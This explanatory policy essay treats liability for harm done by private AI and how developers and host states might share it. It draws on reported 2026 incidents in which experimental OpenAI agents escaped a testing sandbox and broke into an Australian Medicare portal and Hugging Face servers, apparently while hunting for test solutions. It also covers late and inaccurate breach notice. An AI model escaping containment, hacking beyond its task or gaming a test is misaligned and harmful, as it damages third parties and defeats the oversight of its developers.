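# Who pays for harm done by private AI: dividing liability between developers and the states that host them

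## What would it mean for a state to share liability for a private company's AI?

Liability for artificial intelligence determines who must compensate the people and institutions that an AI system harms. Private companies build most of the strongest systems, mainly in the United States and China, and those systems can act over the internet on computers almost anywhere, so the victim may be in a different country from the company. Under ordinary law, the victim seeks compensation from the company. If liability were shared, the state in which the company works would pay part of that compensation, an arrangement with precedents in space flight and nuclear power.

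A 2026 incident in Australia had most of the relevant features. The company was private and American, the victim was a foreign government, and the loss was so small that the public dispute has mostly been about late notice.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was internally training and evaluating an experimental agent, a model that pursues a task through many steps by itself. OpenAI did not intend to release the model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. According to a company statement quoted by the news site IT-Online, the task was to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. The model had difficulty finding the answer there and entered, without authorisation, a non-public part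 of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agency Services Australia runs this portal, which researchers use for aggregate data on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI also found activity at three other public bodies. A model obtained configuration data and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and agents retrieved aggregate survey results, which may have been public, from the Victorian health department. Attempts to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare failed. OpenAI reported no access to individual records at any of the three.

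OpenAI did not notice any of this in June. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs, billions of them by its own count. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery of the Australian breach to 11 August. OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for public tips about security flaws.

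Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from government emails and texts tabled in parliament in November. Staff at Services Australia found the email about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw nine days after the email arrived. The email was wrong on one point that matters to a victim. It reported no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

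Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and reported no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI apologised a few days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company accepted that it should have told the government in mid-August, and said it had waited because it wanted to give a full account (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He called the breaches accidental and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such events (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public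 glare*, 2026).

OpenAI also offered dedicated support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defence in government and industry from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw up recommendations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The article lists no payment for what the breach cost Australia. That cost was modest but included a forensic investigation, repairs, staff time, and the transfer of the portal's data to a newer platform. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister requested the transfer.

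Australia responded with a rapid review by government agencies. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents rapidly. One recommendation is that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the full review remains unpublished, that legislation should reach parliament in 2027, and that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. Little of this is binding yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*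 (2026) points out that the recommendation on incident reporting is only to consider a duty, and that it has no start date.

These plans mostly concern prevention, reporting and punishment rather than compensation. A fine goes to the state that imposes it, whereas compensation goes to whoever suffered the loss. In the Medicare case Australia would receive both because it was also the victim, but if the next agent broke into a private hospital, the state would receive only the fine.

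### Developer, host state and the grounds for paying

A *developer* is the firm or body that trains an AI system and decides how to test and release it. OpenAI's role in June was unusually clear because it trained the model, set the task, chose the safeguards and ran the test. In many AI accidents, a customer gave the instruction or a second company built the product, so lawyers can argue about who did what.

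A *host state* is the state with legal authority over a developer or over its computing sites. For OpenAI as a company, that is the United States. But a firm with its head office in California may train a model in a data centre abroad, and it is disputed which location should count. Information Age reports that the Australian government wants AI companies to train models in Australia because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". If it succeeds, Australia would become a host state because of the computing sites there, and would take on whatever liabilities are attached to that status.

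*Liability* is a duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist even where nobody broke a rule. Of its two main forms, liability for *fault* requires proof that the defendant fell short of some standard of conduct, usually reasonable care, while *strict liability* requires proof only that the defendant caused harm.

A claim over the June breach would proceed quite differently under each. To show fault, Australia would have to argue that a careful developer would not have given an experimental model with reduced safeguards live access to the internet, or would at least have had an alarm that went off. OpenAI has since blocked live access in these research environments, and says its present monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff. The precautions were therefore feasible by September, but leaving them out in June was not necessarily careless. A court would ask what a competent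 developer knew at the time, and the Hugging Face breach, which made the danger obvious, came a month later.

Strict liability would spare Australia that dispute but still leave one over the amount. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Australia's own defences would also come up, because many legal systems reduce damages where the claimant's carelessness contributed to the loss, and some do so even where liability is strict. The portal was an ageing system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that on 27 May the Department of Home Affairs had warned all 104 non-corporate Commonwealth agencies that advanced AI was shortening the time available to fix vulnerabilities. Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why government systems had missed the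 intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

*State responsibility* is a separate body of law that covers the legal consequences, including a duty to make reparation, that follow when a state breaches an international obligation. The size of the harm matters only once there is a breach. A private company's act does not normally count as an act of its state. International law's test for when it does is called *attribution*, and a company does not meet it by doing business in a country under its ordinary laws. OpenAI could therefore be liable for all of Australia's loss while the United States bore no responsibility. A state could also breach its own duty to supervise a developer even if the developer owes nothing under the law of the place where the harm occurred.

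### Three ways a host state could come to pay

**The state broke a duty of its own.** A state may be obliged to take reasonable steps to stop people under its authority from harming other countries (*due diligence*), or a treaty might require it to license and inspect its developers. The claim then depends on what the government did or failed to do, so it fails if the government took reasonable steps, however bad the damage.

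Whether the United States breached any such duty in June is contested, but a victim state has good reason to want this route to exist. In the week after Albanese's disclosure, President Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal risk controls and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and rejected new federal rules, ASPI notes, while Australia was preparing to make incident reports compulsory. Australia can require OpenAI to report what happens to Australian systems, but it has much less power over how OpenAI conducts a training run in America, where the precaution has to be taken. The US government has that power but bears little of the loss when the precaution is missing.

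**It guaranteed the developer's debt.** The state pays because it promised to in a contract, a statute or a treaty, even if it did nothing wrong. A guarantee is therefore useful in the cases the first route misses, where a developer causes a disaster even though its host government was diligent. But it binds only a state that agreed to it, so Australia could not use this route for the June breach without pointing to an American promise that covered it.

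**It was itself the developer.** Suppose a government laboratory had trained the same model and run the same evaluation. The laboratory's conduct is the state's conduct, and no private company is involved. The state would owe whatever a developer owes, and it would also bear state responsibility if the intrusion breached an international obligation. But collecting compensation could be harder than from a company because of *state immunity*, the rule that one state's courts generally cannot hear claims against another state. Governments that direct or test a private firm's system fall somewhere between this route and the first, and their liability would depend a good deal on who decided what.

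The routes to state liability can overlap. A state might guarantee its developers' debts and also neglect to supervise those developers. It could then owe money on both grounds, but a victim should not collect twice for the same loss.

### A guarantee in figures

A *state guarantee* is a state's promise to pay victims what the developer owes, either at once or only when the developer cannot pay. *Recourse* is the state's right to recover its payments from the developer. A *counter-guarantee* is a promise to repay the guarantor, and it may come from the developer, an insurer or another state.

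In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI agent causes harm abroad and a court awards the victims $100 million. Creditors can recover only $40 million from the developer. The developer's host state has guaranteed the debt, and an insurer has given the state a counter-guarantee of up to $50 million.

| | No guarantee | Guarantee only | Guarantee and counter-guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $40m | $100m | $100m |
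| Developer pays | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Insurer pays | – | – | $50m |
| Host state finally bears | $0 | $60m | $10m |
| Victims go without | $60m | $0 | $0 |

If the award is D, the developer's reachable assets are A and the counter-guarantee is C, the host state ultimately bears D − A − C, or nothing when that figure is negative. The form of the guarantee doesn't change this amount, but it does change who waits for the money and who has to collect it. If the state has to pay at once, it pays the victims $100 million, recovers $40 million from the developer and collects $50 million from the insurer, which leaves it bearing $10 million. If the state pays only when the developer defaults, the victims must first pursue the developer for the $40 million.

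If the developer instead has $500 million, the state recovers the full $100 million through recourse and loses only time and legal fees. So a guarantee is expensive only for harms that exceed what the developer can pay. In those cases the developer has run out of money, so a counter-guarantee from it helps little unless it set aside collateral beforehand. A second state could take the insurer's place. For instance, the country of the head office might guarantee the debt, and the country of the data centre might promise to reimburse it for half. That arrangement could work even if the two countries still disagreed about which of them is the host.

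### Three separate debts

People who discuss "state liability for AI" often run together obligations that have different parties and different rules.

Private law or a special statute determines what the developer owes the victim. Australia's claim against OpenAI for the cost of its investigation would be of this kind, and a private company with the same loss would bring the same claim.

Who can claim against the host state depends on whether its liability comes from a guarantee or from the law of state responsibility. Whoever drafts a guarantee chooses who can claim under it, and can let victims claim directly. Under state responsibility, the claim usually belongs to the injured state, which takes it up with the host state's government. General international law does not clearly oblige the injured state to pass the money on to the people who were hurt. This problem does not arise in the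 Medicare case, because the agency that lost the files is part of the state that would bring the claim. It does not arise in the Hugging Face breach either, because an American developer harmed an American company and no second state is involved.

The last debt is between the developer and the host state, and it does not involve the victim or change what the victim receives. The two can settle it years before any accident, through the terms of a licence, a fee or a deposit. It also determines whether state liability would let AI companies off, as the most common objection claims. If the host state keeps full recourse against the developer and enforces it, a solvent developer eventually pays everything, and the guarantee only speeds up payment. If the state waives recourse, the guarantee is a subsidy, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it did without it.

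## What can victims recover from the developer alone?

How much a host state would have to add depends on what victims can already recover from the developer. American courts have not yet decided what a developer owes when its AI agent does damage nobody asked for. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best test case so far, because OpenAI accepts that its agents carried it out and both companies have published detailed accounts.

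### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the test as running with reduced safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a third-party program. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that program and got out. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent was looking for solutions to the test, which the platform might have been storing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and estimated that the activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days.

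The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. A damages claim would mostly be for cleanup costs like these.

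Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being on 31 July. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he had asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build cyber defences. Neither request would reimburse Hugging Face for the cleanup.

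### Negligence

After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that if an OpenAI employee had broken in in the course of the job, OpenAI would have to pay even if its managers had been careful. He added that the law treats an AI agent very differently. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs because the employee is a person who can commit them, and an AI agent is not a legal person.

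Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* looks to agency law to fill the gap. Under this approach, a company may be liable for what its AI agent did if it authorised the act, expressly or by implication, or knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. This fits the Hugging Face case badly because OpenAI had authorised hacking only inside the sandbox. The article also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims over job-screening software proceed. But the alleged agent was Workday, a company working for employers, so the ruling does not establish that a program can be an agent.

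Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, finds a gap where several companies' agents hand tasks to each other, because the statute does not settle which company has lost the defence. That problem does not arise here, as all the agents were OpenAI's. AB 316 removes a defence but does not establish liability, so Hugging Face would still need a ground for its claim, and the most obvious one is negligence.

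A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, describes a Washington panel that went through these elements using the Hugging Face intrusion as an example.

Hugging Face has good evidence of carelessness, most of it from OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI's responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, also before the Australian breach, an internal team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission. Axios reports that OpenAI concedes, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have led to an earlier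 response. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, describing the hack in the complaint as "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

OpenAI has responded publicly that every major AI lab has run into the same problem (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). That would be only limited help in court, because American judges have held since the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that OpenAI could still rely on the lack of precedent, but the next defendant will find it hard to call such an accident unforeseeable.

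Injury may be harder to prove than carelessness. American courts often reject negligence claims for financial loss alone when the claimant suffered no physical injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the defendant. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb. Hugging Face would have to argue that corrupted servers count as damaged property. OpenAI would also ask the court to reduce the award because the agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own dataset processor.

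In a negligence case, the court examines only part of what the developer did, even if the victim wins. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

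### Liability without fault

American product liability law may let victims avoid the argument about care, but only against those who sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. The system mainly responsible at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never released. Victims have better prospects with agents on the market, though courts have not settled whether software is a "product". Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would treat AI systems as products, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Some states have proposed the opposite, a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

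An old common-law rule also imposes strict liability for blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. Under the American Law Institute's current formulation, which many courts follow, the activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that frontier models meet the second condition by their makers' own account, since the companies say that the models' hacking ability is growing quickly and that guardrails will always be imperfect.

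Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, whereas Hugging Face lost data and staff time. A claimant whose hospital or power supply failed would have a much stronger claim. Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Courts do apply strict liability to blasting, which is also useful, but they have been slow to extend it to new activities, so a victim would be unwise to count on it.

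### Hacking laws and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes breaking into a computer a federal offence and also lets victims sue, but the state of mind it requires is an obstacle. Under the most promising provision, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the unauthorised access that caused it must be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the models to enter Hugging Face.

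Cohen and colleagues think a plaintiff could still plausibly argue that running a capable model on hacking tasks, with the safeguards off and a route to the internet, was reckless. Their best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction. But Morris released his program deliberately, while OpenAI was trying, though poorly, to contain its models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also rules out civil suits over negligent software design, so proving carelessness would not be enough.

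A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would remove much of this difficulty. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This is close to a negligence standard, with criminal penalties. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

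Hugging Face would receive no money from the suits already under way over the intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking statute, either knowingly or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group seeks an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

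California's suit, filed on 16 November, asks for an injunction, an order to abate a public nuisance, and civil penalties, paid to the state, of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or about $88 million if it instead counted every recorded action at Hugging Face.

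### Strict liability by statute

Weil wants legislatures to make developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, which courts probably won't do. Developers would then have a reason to spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, including on precautions that no court would think to demand. Weil adds that liability works even if people don't agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. It also protects people who aren't the developer's customers and so can't respond to harm by switching suppliers. Hugging Face, for example, had no purchases from OpenAI that it could threaten to stop.

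Weil was replying to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who favoured a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Frazier worried that differing state liability laws would slow innovation and burden small developers most. Weil answers that strict liability has no compliance rules that could differ between states, so a company faces the same incentive everywhere. Weil is right about the incentive, but a small developer may still be unable to afford insurance.

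Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would impose a narrow form of strict liability. The developer would have to pay if the victim showed that the AI system's conduct would be a tort for a human, and that neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Hugging Face would have a strong claim under this rule, because breaking into servers is plainly wrongful when a human does it. OpenAI was both the user and the developer, so no one else would be to blame.

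The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a broader model bill in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous by statute. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

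- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The Hugging Face intrusion falls far below these thresholds, so the company would again have to rely on a negligence claim. The bill does much more for victims of a disaster that meets the thresholds. It covers models that a developer never released. Every developer in the chain that produced the model is liable for the full damages, and the developers divide them among themselves afterwards. Companies with day-to-day control over a developer are liable too, which makes it harder to avoid liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with no money.

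The bill also voids contracts that make other firms indemnify the developer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms do not bind an injured stranger, but they can move the final cost to a customer who could not have prevented the harm.

Existing statutes do less for victims. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and the law gives people hurt in an accident no new claim for damages.

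The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

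Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use professionally. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore recover nothing. Its claim would also fail because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes the same gap in the EU's AI Act, whose incident-reporting duties begin once a model is on the market. Both laws are poorly suited to accidents during training and testing, when a developer may be running its strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

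### If the victim is abroad

Suppose the agents had broken into a private hospital in Lyon, shut down its systems and injured patients. Everyone affected could sue in France, because French courts can hear claims over damage suffered there. Under EU rules, the law of the place where the damage occurred would normally apply, so the courts would use French law rather than AB 316, a Californian statute.

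If OpenAI's assets in Europe are too small to pay a French judgment, the claimants have to take it to the United States, where recognition is mostly a matter of state law. California courts generally enforce foreign awards of money, but not fines or penalties. They can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. American courts tend to judge that by their own constitutional standards, which depend on whether the defendant aimed its conduct at the place where it was sued. OpenAI could argue that it never aimed anything at Lyon and that the agent chose the target. The United States signed the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments in 2022, but signing alone does not oblige it to enforce them, and no other treaty settles the question.

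The claimants could instead sue in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters and cannot dispute jurisdiction. OpenAI could ask the judge to send the case to France on the grounds that a French court would be more convenient. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent claims over the Bhopal gas leak, which had killed thousands of people in India, to the Indian courts, on condition that Union Carbide accept their jurisdiction. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million; India had sought about $3 billion. An AI case would be harder to send away, since the test, the staff and the records would all be in California. A Californian judge might still apply French law.

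The developer's records matter more than usual. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it had logs of the attack and still could not name the model behind it. Porcaro, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach. A victim with fewer engineers might never find out who was responsible. Even a victim whose logs show what an agent did needs the developer's evidence of why the agent was able to do it, such as which safeguards the developer removed and which alarms it ignored. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August telling it to preserve everything connected with the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

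A foreign hospital has no such standing with OpenAI, but a US statute lets parties to foreign proceedings ask an American court for evidence held by someone in its district. Judges can also draw inferences without seeing inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, that may be enough evidence of fault.

Foreign governments can bring claims too. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Unlike most injured patients, a province can afford years of litigation.

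### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Every remedy so far assumes the defendant has enough money to pay. The institute's model bill does not require developers to hold assets or insurance, even though its findings describe harm too large for victims to absorb or insure against. If a developer cannot pay in full, victims are not fully compensated, and the developer has less reason to prevent the harm. Economists call such a defendant *judgment-proof*. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out the standard analysis in 1986.

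Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, H the harm and A the assets a court can reach. Under strict liability the developer can never pay more than the smaller of H and A, so it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·min(H, A)

The best outcome for society is for the developer to minimise x + p(x)·H, its spending on precaution plus the expected harm. When the developer's assets, A, are at least H, it has reason to minimise the same sum, and strict liability works as Weil describes. When A is smaller than H, the developer ignores any harm above its assets and spends too little on precaution.

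For example, a developer with $20 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $200 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Expected cost of an accident | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $1,000m | $500m | $500m |
| Paid by the developer | $200m | $100m | $100m |
| Left with the victims | $800m | $400m | $400m |

The precaution is worth $500 million to society but only $100 million to the developer, so the developer does not buy it. The developer would need at least $40 billion of reachable assets for the precaution to pay for itself. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet say what would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe or what that would cost. Real developers also care about their reputations and about staying out of prison. But whatever the numbers, liability gives a developer too little reason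 to take precautions when the harm could exceed its reachable assets. Those assets can be much lower than its market value suggests, since its shares would probably collapse in the week after its model did $100 billion of damage.

Negligence does better than strict liability on this one point. A developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. A developer that skips it faces a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. A developer therefore needs $20 billion in assets, rather than $40 billion, for the precaution to be worth taking. This result depends on a court knowing about the precaution and treating it as part of reasonable care. However, the victims of a careful developer recover nothing from it.

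Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that it can pay for, if the same conduct risked a disaster too large for it to compensate. Hugging Face's modest losses might then support a very large award. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages.

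If the host state owes the remaining $80 billion, the victims recover all their losses. The developer still cannot lose more than $20 billion, so it still skips the precaution. But the precaution is now worth $400 million to the treasury, twice its price. The government therefore has a financial reason to require it, and would save money even if it paid the full price itself. It is less clear whether finance ministries would respond to a 1% risk that may fall on a later government.

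The guarantee matters most when the victims live abroad. If they all live in the host state, the country already bears the full $100 billion, and its government has a strong reason to regulate. If nine in ten live elsewhere, and the developer's $20 billion is shared evenly among all the victims, the host country loses the $20 billion plus $8 billion of uncompensated harm to its own residents. Halving the risk of losing $28 billion is worth $140 million, so a government that counted only its own country's losses would not require the $200 million precaution. In this example, the same is true whenever fewer than a quarter of the victims live in the host state. If the guarantee makes the state owe the other $80 billion, the country's possible loss returns to $100 billion, and the precaution is worth requiring.

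### The case for leaving the state out

The obvious objection is that taxpayers would pay for a private company's accident, even though they did not train the model and would share in its profits only through tax. Most countries accept, at least in principle, that polluters should pay for the harm they cause, and Weil compares AI to pollution. On this view, a developer with too little money to cover the harm should have to buy insurance or put down a deposit, or be stopped from taking the risk.

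Another objection is that developers would take more risks with a government behind them, and they would if the state waived recourse. But a guarantee that leaves the developer in the worked example liable for the first $20 billion would not make it less careful, because it was already ignoring losses above that sum. A developer with $50 billion at stake would pay for the precaution voluntarily because it would save $250 million by doing so, but a full guarantee without recourse would remove that saving. Even a guarantee with full recourse encourages some risk-taking, because cloud providers and business partners who know that the state will pay have less reason to scrutinize the developer's safety.

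These are good arguments for making the developer pay first and hold as much money as it can, but the last $80 billion would still be unpaid. If the host state doesn't pay it, that loss falls on the patients, hospitals and businesses that suffered it, and then on their governments, which pay for emergency care, disability benefits and rebuilding. Taxpayers therefore pay for much of it anyway, and when the victims are abroad, those taxpayers are in countries that collected little or no tax from the developer.

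## Is a state already answerable for what its AI companies do?

When an AI accident costs more than the developer can pay, the victims' countries have an interest in claiming the rest from the developer's host state. Such claims would usually fail under general international law, the rules that bind all states without a special treaty. A private company's act almost never counts as an act of its state. States do have to take reasonable care that people on their territory don't injure other countries, but governments disagree about whether this duty covers computer intrusions, and no international court has applied it to AI.

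### When a company's act counts as the state's

The basic text on state responsibility is the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as custom, meaning unwritten law that states follow because they believe it binds them. A state is responsible when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A claimant has to prove both, and has to find the obligation elsewhere, because the articles deal only with what follows from a breach. Many of the obligations that might apply to AI are still uncertain, according to Mondaq.

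Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. Article 5 adds the conduct of bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison, but only while they exercise that authority. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and looking up what Victoria spends on skin medicines is not an exercise of American governmental authority.

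Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the Court would not attribute the rebels' abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The Court kept this test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. A government that subsidises a developer's data centres or buys its chatbots has far less than effective control over what an agent does to a foreign server.

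Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran's leaders did this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, by endorsing the occupation and choosing to prolong it. The US government's enthusiasm for its AI industry falls far short of adopting the companies' conduct as its own.

Australia would also have to contradict its prime minister. Asked whether a state was behind the June intrusion, Albanese said there was "no suggestion of foreign actors" and that OpenAI had been doing its own research, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* The United States could be answerable if an American agency had commissioned or directed the test, but nobody has suggested that one did.

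### The duty to prevent harm from one's own territory

Australia could avoid the attribution problem by complaining about what the US government itself failed to do. The United States won the case that set the oldest precedent. In the 1920s and 1930s a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border onto farms in Washington State. In a 1935 treaty Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal settle the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000, and in 1941 it declared that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

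*Trail Smelter*, which lawyers cite constantly, is weaker support for Australia than that declaration suggests. Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for any damage the tribunal found, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless.

The ICJ gave the duty a broader basis in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. In the Court's view, every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This rule covers more than pollution and physical harm, so it is the most promising one for a victim of hacking. But the state must know about the acts, and the Court refused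 to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory. It inferred Albania's knowledge partly from the close watch Albania kept on that stretch of coast.

In 2010 the Court explained in more detail what care a state must take. Argentina had sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river between them. The Court held that the two countries' river treaty required Uruguay to have suitable rules and to exercise some vigilance in enforcing them against both private and public operators. It added that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify Argentina properly before authorising the mills, but it did not find that the mill in operation had caused unlawful pollution. It declared the breach and awarded no money.

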